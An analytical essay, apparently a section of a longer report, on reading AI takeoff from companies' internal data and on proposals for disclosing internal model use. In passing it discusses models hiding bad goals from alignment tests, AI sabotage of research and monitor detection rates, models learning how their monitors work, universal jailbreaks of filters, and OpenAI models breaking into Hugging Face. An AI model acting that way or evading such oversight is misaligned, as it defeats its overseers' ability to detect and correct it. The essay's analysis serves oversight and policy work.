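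Saturated tests make progress look slower than it is, and they leave the measured trend dependent on a few recent models. *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (dprkay, 2026), redrew METR's chart of AECI scores in several ways. The scores fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, lower than METR's figure of 1.9 times. A forecaster who thinks the jump was a one-off should extrapolate from the lower figure.

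People probably overestimate how much AI raises their own productivity. In a survey on AI use published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate AI's help. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

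Relying on Anthropic alone is risky because it may not be typical. METR's estimate for all developers together was only 1.4x. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says that he and others had written off Google DeepMind. Its latest Gemini models have caught up on public tests, even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that AI assistance does not yet decide which company leads. But outsiders can't see DeepMind's best internal models either, and Tadepalli thinks they are probably still behind.

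Forecasters' track record suggests that the distortions have not cancelled out. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Most people had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders mostly overestimated progress, but only slightly.

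Missing information could explain this pattern, since company leaders see the unreleased models and the others don't. But Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that outsiders already had much of the information and did not believe it. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that their research was speeding up, and he asks why people needed METR staff to confirm it. Outsiders had some reason to be cautious, because a company preparing to sell shares benefits from appearing to accelerate, but Todd's results suggest that they were too cautious.

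### How much a quiet year should count

Suppose an observer gives even odds to a fast takeoff and to slow change, and then watches released products for a year without seeing a jump in capability. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. If a takeoff would usually show up in products, the chance of seeing no jump might be 0.2 under a fast takeoff and 0.9 under slow change. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new probability of a fast takeoff:

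0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

Now suppose that companies in a takeoff would probably keep their best models for their own research. The chance of seeing no jump under a fast takeoff might then be 0.7:

0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 44%

The observer has seen the same products in both cases. In the second case, the quiet year is hardly evidence, because it would have been likely either way. An observer who thinks both assumptions about the companies are equally likely should use the average chance, 0.45, which gives 33%.

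Holding models back weakens the evidence from a visible jump less than it weakens the evidence from a quiet period. A visible jump would raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 89% under the first assumption and to 75% under the second. Outsiders who suspect that companies are holding models back should therefore give little weight to quiet periods but still take visible jumps seriously.

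Counting each quiet period as fresh evidence is also a mistake. Under the first assumption, treating three quiet years as independent would cut the probability of a fast takeoff to about 1%. But if the years are quiet because of a standing policy of keeping the best models in-house, they share a cause, and the second and third add little evidence.

In reality, Mythos Preview was a visible jump in 2026, and Anthropic has published scores for several unreleased models. The example applies better to companies such as xAI, which are not known to have published anything about how far ahead their internal models are of their released ones.

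### A forecast that depends on one hidden number

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a simple forecast of when an "automated coder" would arrive (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The group defines this as an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast depends on how much AI speeds up coding inside AI companies.

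An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the forecast tracks uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2x, that the added part doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. The time remaining is then:

months = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ (present uplift − 1))

At an uplift of 2x, the added part has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little more than four doublings, or 21 months.

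| Uplift in August 2026 | Months to an automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 13 | September 2027 |

Each of these starting points had some support. METR measured an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x in a study published in February, but thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average of 4x. Kokotajlo settled on 2x after considering both, along with a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI made research labour as a whole 1.7 times as fast. Two people who agreed on the whole model could therefore still disagree by 20 months because they trusted different studies of current uplift.

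The final threshold matters much less. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the figure in the group's more detailed model, adds less than four months. The doubling time matters more than the threshold, since shortening it from 5 months to 3.5 for the added part reduces the 21 months to 15.

Outsiders can't see the doubling time of AI coding uplift either. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff surveys put this uplift at 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

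The group argues that exaggeration by staff doesn't affect the doubling time if they exaggerate by the same proportion each time. But the two survey figures may not be comparable, because the earlier one is a median from respondents selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding agent, while the later one is a geometric mean. Staff may also have become more enthusiastic once they had a much better model. If the true uplift in April was 2x, the part above 1x had grown only fourfold since September.

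A reader raised a more basic objection in a comment under the forecast. Even a very large uplift shows only that AI makes human programmers faster, but the milestone depends on AI being able to do without them.

Lifland and colleagues also tried two measures that are easier to observe. One was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. They said this measure had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. The other was the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To use it, they had to guess how much a company would earn by the time it had an automated coder. The threshold for uplift takes less guesswork, but outsiders can't measure uplift.

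All three methods gave similar dates, which encouraged the authors. They admitted they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing them.

### From behind schedule to five months ahead

The AI Futures Project has regularly compared events with its *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The three forecasters had been impressed by newly released models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and by METR's measurements of the length of tasks such models could complete.

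By August, the group put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

AI's contribution to research lagged further behind the scenario than the other quantities did, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began in 2025. Forecasters who can't observe this contribution can misjudge its past level as well as its future. In August, the group also made its first separate estimates of the contribution from public models and from models inside the companies.

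METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the AI-driven acceleration METR had found was 5 months ahead of *AI 2027*. The August figure combined many indicators, while the November one covers only how much AI is speeding up progress, so the change between them doesn't mean that events had suddenly overtaken the scenario on every front. The group had received an outside estimate of the quantity it had been least able to observe, and the estimate was much higher than expected.

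The calculation starts from two of METR's judgments: that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7x. Dividing the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives this result:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The remaining factors then contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15x, which multiplied by AI's contribution gives 2x. A simpler method is to credit AI with 80% of the extra speed. That would put its contribution at 1.8x, so the choice of method matters little here.

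Uncertainty in the inputs matters much more. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3x or 3x, which would mean an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2x or 2.4x with AI's share still at 80%. If the overall speed-up is 2x but AI accounts for only half of it, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.4x.

Some of the best-informed people outside the companies had not expected a large AI-driven speed-up. Even under its fastest set of assumptions, Lifland and colleagues' August model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November below 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

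A result this surprising could mean that the model was wrong, that the measurement was too high, or both. The bottom of METR's range implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2x, which is what Greenblatt had expected. Lifland and colleagues treated the model as wrong and looked for reasons, but they called their analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusions. METR had seen far more evidence than it could publish, which is a good reason to give its central estimate more weight than the public data alone would justify. But without access to that evidence, the forecasters have a harder time finding out what their model got wrong.

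The group then forecast when AI systems would be good enough at research for a company to prefer them to the best human team, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. One method kept only those runs of the group's August model that reproduced the 1.7x speed-up, and gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when the runs also had to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2x in May. Extending the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much research work Claude does gave late 2027, and extending the trend in staff members' reports of how much AI helps their own work gave mid-2028.

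The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps, several of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. In August, by contrast, the revenue and time-horizon methods used mostly public information.

All the forecasters now expect superhuman AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks the group's forecasts moved in the right direction but puts the chance of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

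### Reasons to expect slower progress

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but by late November he thought people had reacted too strongly. He doubts the polls in which Anthropic's employees said AI made them 12 times as fast. He finds the implications of even a 7x speedup, the figure he used in his own earlier analysis, absurd. By Greenblatt's formula for software progress, making researchers seven times as fast is equivalent to multiplying their computing power for experiments by 7^(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 11. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or by Tadepalli's calculation firing 98% of its researchers, to giving up its best models.

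OpenAI asked its own staff about a similar trade-off. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates that these answers imply an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He expects the true uplift to be a little higher.

The gap between 12x and 1.3x has several causes. OpenAI's question compares new models with GPT-5.2, so it leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 already gave. The figures also come from different companies, and answers about a hypothetical trade may be no more reliable than answers about speed. Tadepalli suspects that the form of the question affects the answer, since someone who readily says "12 times as productive" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive". If these were figures for coding uplift, the August forecast would put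 an automated coder about 4 months away at 12x and about 30 months away at 1.3x.

METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. A one-line summary of the AP (2026) story left out this limit when it described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Much of research is less well specified, because someone has to decide what to study and notice when a result makes no sense.

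*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs on work inside those companies. The measure is the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates derived from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by factors of more than 100.

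These ratios partly reflect how different the tasks are. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic grading, while a task at work may depend on unwritten knowledge of a project. The benchmark figures are also extrapolated from general capability scores rather than measured directly. Naam finds that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than either forecast implied. A constant gap would matter less for forecasting, because performance on real work could still improve as quickly as performance on benchmarks. If the gap keeps widening, benchmark scores will increasingly overstate how close companies are to automating research.

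Even full automation of AI research might not quickly produce AI that outperforms people at everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress often argue that AI will need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect, and METR's report contains no evidence on whether they are right.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue more broadly that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on institutions than on capability. On this view, most workplaces could still change gradually even if METR is entirely right about Anthropic.

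Anthropic's experience gives this view some support. The company has strong reasons to adopt its own AI and few of the obstacles that a hospital or government department would face. Even so, its employees have found that human attention limits how much they can do with AI. Organisations with older computer systems and stricter rules will probably adapt more slowly.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is less reassuring about dangers that arise inside an AI company. A fast takeoff could happen in a handful of companies that have already reorganised their research around AI, without hospitals or banks changing how they work. A model could also cause harm outside those companies before most institutions had adopted anything like it. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face even though nobody there had chosen to use them. The argument is therefore a better guide to how fast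 AI changes ordinary work than to whether a company could lose control of its most capable model.

### Which disputes internal data could settle

Companies could largely settle some of these disputes with records they probably already have. Tadepalli and Cotra disagree about whether Anthropic's researchers received unusually large amounts of compute for experiments. Greenblatt's formula implies that doubling that compute relative to its usual trend would by itself raise the overall pace of progress to 1.24x. Quarterly figures for experiment compute would show how much of the acceleration could have come from extra compute, but not how much AI contributed.

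Outsiders could also judge Anthropic's pace of progress better if they had its records. With every internal model's results on every test, they could repeat METR's analysis and see how much its result depends on a few models. They could narrow METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x, but some uncertainty would remain because part of the range comes from assumptions about task difficulty. Comparable results from OpenAI and Google would show whether Anthropic's pace is unusual.

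Uplift is harder to determine, because the companies may not know it themselves. More staff surveys would have the same problems as the existing ones. A company could get much better evidence by randomly assigning research tasks to be done with or without its newest model, then measuring how long they took and how good the results were. Even this would miss some of the benefit, since researchers with AI also attempt projects they would otherwise have skipped.

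How soon AI will automate research and whether a takeoff would sustain itself are separate questions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that automation is coming soon, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence. Progress would keep accelerating only if better models added enough research labour to substantially increase total research effort, and if that extra effort improved the models enough to make each round faster than the last.

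Davidson thinks Anthropic's doubling rules out the view that a compute shortage would already have cancelled most of the benefit of extra labour. He still finds it plausible that compute will become the limit later. But his first conclusion assumes that labour caused the doubling. If extra compute for experiments caused much of it, as Tadepalli suspects, the doubling is weaker evidence of what AI labour could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

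Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Past data can't show that it will compound, and even insiders may need several quarters to find out. On a recent trend, Anthropic's best score rises by about 29 AECI points a year, or about 7 a quarter. If the pace then increased by 20%, the next quarter's gain would be less than 9 points. The extra 1.5 points or so is about as large as Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, and that lead had a wide margin of error.

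AI companies' internal data is of little use for testing the claim that institutions will slow AI's effects on society. The relevant evidence is in the organisations that use AI, and much of it will appear only after capable models have been available for some time. An AI company's records could show how quickly one willing organisation adapted, but not how quickly others will.

More of the data that companies already report would also not show whether a model has secret goals. Companies report results from alignment tests, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. A model that had learned to hide bad goals could get the same scores as one with good goals.

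## Proposals for disclosing more, and their costs

In 2026, researchers published several detailed lists of what AI companies could report about the models they use internally. Late in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures about unreleased models, a kind of data that companies rarely share. The main disputes are now over who should see the rest, how soon, and whether publishing it could make AI more dangerous.

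### Fifteen questions for AI companies

Charnock and colleagues drew up 15 questions about the models a company uses for privileged tasks such as AI research. The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

On capabilities, a company would explain how these models are related to its public ones, where they are much better, and how they score on a few public tests of research skill. On usage, it would list the tasks the models do and say whether they usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. It would also say what proportion of changes to the systems that train new models are reviewed by a human expert. On safety, it would describe its safeguards and how hard it has tried to defeat them. On governance, it would say who can use the models and which uses it forbids.

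Charnock and colleagues would start with four items:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' capabilities differ, broadly, from those of public models
- which safety measures are in place
- what proportion of training-pipeline changes an expert reviews, and how

These proposals were chosen because they are expected to bring large benefits with little burden on the companies. Anthropic, for example, already promises that its risk reports will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models.

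The four answers would help people checking a company's safety practices more than they would help forecasters. None of them concerns how much AI speeds up research. The question about capabilities calls only for a broad description, so Anthropic's description of Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" might count as an answer. The proportion of changes that experts review would be the most useful of the four. If it kept falling, people would be checking less of the work that shapes future models, as would happen in a gradual loss of control. No company is known to have published this proportion.

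A company could keep that number high by having an expert glance at every change or by bundling many changes into one. Even without these tactics, 90% would mean little if the other 10% included changes to what the model is rewarded for. This is a good reason to also ask how the company reviews changes.

### Measuring how far AI research has been automated

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that would reveal more about research acceleration and delegation. It pays particular attention to the "oversight gap", the difference between how much understanding and control AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap, because AI produces more work to check and researchers lose touch with the details, but it could also narrow it, because AI leaves extensive logs and can help with the checking.

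No single metric captures this. A company may involve AI in more of its major decisions because the AI has become more reliable, but Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if reviewers also found more faults in its work.

The table covers eight of the metrics. Chan and colleagues discuss weaknesses of the tests, but most of the entries on gaming and the scenarios are inferences from how each metric works.

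| Metric | What it would reveal | How a company could game it | Which scenarios it would help tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models' scores on tests of research skill | Internal lead | Train on similar tasks, or report only some tests | Fast takeoff and slow change, if the lead keeps widening |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Pace of progress | Choose tests on which efficiency has changed least | Compounding progress and a one-time speed-up |
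| How compute is divided among activities | Research acceleration, and how much AI the staff use | Label research as product work | Fast takeoff and slow change |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Delegation, roughly | Move costs between categories | Fast takeoff and slow change, weakly |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Delegation | Count a manager's signature as a human decision | Gradual loss of control and slow change |
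| How researchers spend their time | Delegation, including time spent on checking | Log other work as checking | Gradual loss of control and slow change |
| Faults in AI's work, by level of review | How well people check | Look for fewer faults | Gradual loss of control and slow change |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Known misbehaviour | Search less, or define "attempt" narrowly | A model with secret goals, but only if someone catches it |

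Compute efficiency would probably be the most useful metric for judging whether a takeoff has begun. If the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of three every year, software would be improving quickly but steadily. Factors of three, five and nine in successive years would suggest that progress was speeding up. The metric would not show whether people or AI had found the improvements, so outsiders would also need to know how much work the AI was doing.

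Compute's share of research spending is harder to interpret. A company that spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on researchers has a share of 75%. The share would rise if AI replaced some researchers, but also if chips became more expensive or the company trained a larger model.

Another of the metrics could make incident counts more informative. A company would instruct an AI to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its working environment and record how often the company's monitoring caught the attempt. If the monitoring caught 30% of these planted attempts and the company had found six real ones, the true number might be about 20 (6 ÷ 0.3). The estimate would be too low if real attempts were better hidden. Chan and colleagues also point out that a model told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted. Still, the detection rate is one of the few numbers that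 are relevant to a model with secret goals, because it suggests how likely the company would be to notice sabotage.

Companies have begun to report some metrics of this kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI has published figures on staff productivity, experiment speed, and how often people had to intervene in tasks of different lengths. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had proposed values of these metrics that would trigger limits. Anthropic has a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but outsiders don't know, for example, how little human review it would accept. A company that hasn't fixed such values in advance can explain away each new figure.

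### A yardstick for unreleased models

Test scores are a poor way to compare unreleased models across companies, because each company chooses its tests and many tests are saturated. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a shared measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and its logarithm is the same quantity as pretraining loss:

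log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(each token, given the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). With natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at around 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

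A company can measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, so disclosing it then could give outsiders warning before a model's release. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the rate of 0.022 a year that Cotra and Denain calculate for OpenAI before 2026, but it takes less than five months at the newer rate of 0.156 a year.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and objecting to loss as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures from his reply:

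| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same | 140 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the AECI. It is uncertain how much progress the measure misses. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (range 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models.

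Comparing companies is difficult too, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the sum in the formula is −1,000 for both. If one company splits the passage into 1,100 tokens and the other into 1,450, their models score 0.91 and 0.69, and the lower score looks like a huge advance. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look better than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and OpenAI's test text came from its own codebase. oaoage reports that for now, outsiders can compare only how steeply the companies' curves fall.

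A company facing a limit on pre-training perplexity would want its perplexity to look worse than it should. In an extreme example from *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might struggle to detect manipulation if a company changed its training objective or data for reasons that sounded legitimate. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. They expect a third party could easily make a shared test set, and they support the proposal despite its faults.

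Kaplan also fears that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he considers this riskier, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

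Most of these objections are weaker when companies publish perplexity without treating it as a limit. A company then has less reason to make its models look worse, and outsiders can read the figure alongside the AECI. Together, the two measures show roughly how much of a model's improvement came from pretraining, how fast models are improving, and how far ahead the unreleased ones are. They don't show how much of the development work companies delegate to AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that this share, and whether monitoring is improving, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

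### Who should learn what, and when

Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular report on internal use to a section in each system card, because a system card could leave out work unconnected to the model being released. They would have companies report every 90 days or when their use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. At Anthropic's recent pace, its best AECI score can rise in 90 days by as much as the gap between its best released and unreleased models in early December. The 90-day schedule alone would therefore be too slow, and the timeliness of reports would depend heavily on what counts as a significant change. Companies would decide that themselves unless someone defined it more precisely.

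Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues call for a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Their proposal, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, would require the company to argue that the model is safe to use. One report would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU, which would save work. Information about threats posed by the company's own staff would go mainly to regulators.

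Charnock and colleagues describe a related IAPS idea, that a company should update its report when a change invalidates its earlier argument for safety. The length of the update would depend on how much the danger had grown. Charnock and colleagues would still require a company to report new privileged uses, even when it thinks the old argument covers them. They warn that frequent updates could tempt companies to rush.

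Stix and colleagues propose that a company write a system card before internal use begins and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They suggest that governments could offer better security and access to energy in return.

Under the proposal by Stix and colleagues, officials would have had a system card for Claude Mythos Preview by the day Anthropic's staff began using the model, six weeks before the public announcement. A company relying only on a 90-day schedule that started when staff began using the model could have waited until seven weeks after the announcement to report.

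Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wants companies to disclose much more. In October 2024, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in *Time* that a company should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, even if the model is still in development. They also called for companies to publish their safety arguments and the goals and rules they train models to follow, and for whistleblower protection. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo argued that secrecy increases both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of a small group using it to seize power. When a company is secretive, only a few of its own alignment experts can examine a warning sign that scientists everywhere could otherwise help to study.

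In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney agree that the public and policymakers can't see the dangers of unreleased models. They want more transparency, but they also want the models protected from rival companies, hackers and America's adversaries, who would gain a lot by stealing them.

Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for evidence about misalignment. Nobody yet knows how to interpret such evidence reliably, so more readers might notice more mistakes. Data on how a company divides its compute is easier to interpret, and a few competent officials or reviewers could probably learn most of what matters from it. The case for publishing that data is therefore weaker, unless those officials are unwilling or unable to act.

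### Five objections

Disclosure could make companies race, especially if it revealed that a company was shifting compute to internal research. Charnock and colleagues would give such figures only to regulators or to reviewers under nondisclosure agreements, and they consider the remaining risk small. OpenAI's disclosure in November offers some support for that view. Pachocki admitted that it gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Mowshowitz then called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too. Within two weeks of the disclosure, Anthropic had published its own and offered to work on shared measures. Outsiders can't see whether any company also sped up its research in response.

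Companies also worry about trade secrets. Disclosing that "staff use the model to write training data" reveals little, but disclosing which data, at what stage and with what checks could save a competitor months of work. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing the general description and sharing the details only with regulators and trusted reviewers.

Publishing details about safeguards could help people defeat them, and perhaps help models do so too, since a model might read a description of the system that monitors it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods for shaping a model's behaviour, which companies can usually describe safely, from the monitors and filters that catch violations. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers confidential access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks",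 prompts that work against a model's safeguards in general, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters.

A company that must publish what it finds has a reason to look less closely. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's warning about this and respond that reviewers can keep their findings confidential. Regulators could also reduce the problem by requiring companies to report how much they searched, so that readers could give less weight to a clean record that rests on few checks.

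The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't verify what companies report. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold them to a written record. That risk may deter false statements, but a company can also mislead with true ones, as Anthropic's August statement about its research speed could have. A written record is much more useful when someone outside the company can check it against the underlying data.

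### Comparing the remedies

Delaying publication protects plans that soon become obvious anyway, such as which public model a new one is based on. But delayed figures would give poor warning of a fast takeoff, because models may have improved a great deal by the time outsiders read the figures. Companies could send confidential reports to regulators during the delay.

Companies can also publish growth rates instead of amounts. This would help with the dispute between Cotra and Tadepalli over how much extra compute contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. Suppose a company set its compute for experiments at 100 in one year and reported 180 the next, when its usual growth would have given 150. It would have 1.2 times the expected compute, which by Greenblatt's formula would have made software progress about 9% faster (1.2^0.45 ≈ 1.09). The company would not have to reveal how many chips it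 had, but if a single year's true figure leaked, competitors could work out all the others.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. With so few companies, a total can hide a large change at one of them, which outsiders would need to know about. Suppose four companies of equal size each use 20% of their compute to run AI for their own research, and one raises its share to 60%. The industry average rises to 30%, the same as if all four had raised their shares to 30%, which would be far less alarming.

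Confidential filings can include much more detail than public reports, but officials need the power and expertise to question what they receive. Repeated deep-access reviews are better at finding errors the company has missed, as happened when METR questioned Anthropic in 2025. Reviewing several companies at once, as METR did in May, also lets outsiders learn whether one company is unusual. These reviews are slow and expensive, though, and depend on access that companies can withdraw.

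Staff can point out what a report omits. Whistleblower protection exposes few trade secrets when employees go to officials rather than the press. It works less well when companies file reports confidentially, because engineers who never see a filing can't notice that it is wrong. Letting the relevant staff read the filings would help, and Stix and colleagues' proposal to share system cards with cleared employees would have a similar effect. Neither measure would reveal failures that nobody inside the company has noticed.

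### Releasing models sooner

Outsiders could also learn more if companies released their models earlier. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that rules meant to make AI safer can widen the gap between internal and public models. A requirement to report at release that is stricter than California's would give companies more reason to keep models internal. Requiring the report when internal use begins, as IAPS proposes, would largely remove this problem.

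The AI Futures Project thinks that when a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the company should ideally release it to the public before using it for its own research. The project estimates that giving access only to selected partners loses most of the benefit, because society learns much more about what a model can do from a full release.

The obvious objection to releasing models sooner is that people could misuse them. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces this danger in the short term, when a model could first help someone cause a catastrophe. Over one to five years, the effect is less clear, because public use would reveal dangers and let more people build defences, and society might cope better with a series of small advances than with one large jump after a long delay. The case for delay also depends on the threat. Defenders are probably at a greater disadvantage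 against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, but companies can more easily train a model to refuse biological requests without hurting defenders. A company that always kept defenders well ahead of attackers might reduce misuse further, but this would require great discipline and lose the company many sales.

Releasing the model would also help rival companies with their research. The essay suggests blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun trying to do. But the block would make it harder for outsiders to test how useful the model is for AI research, which is one of the main things they need to know.

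Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was a compromise. Outside reviewers who could test such a model themselves would learn more than they could from the company's results, and the risk of misuse would be lower than with a general release.
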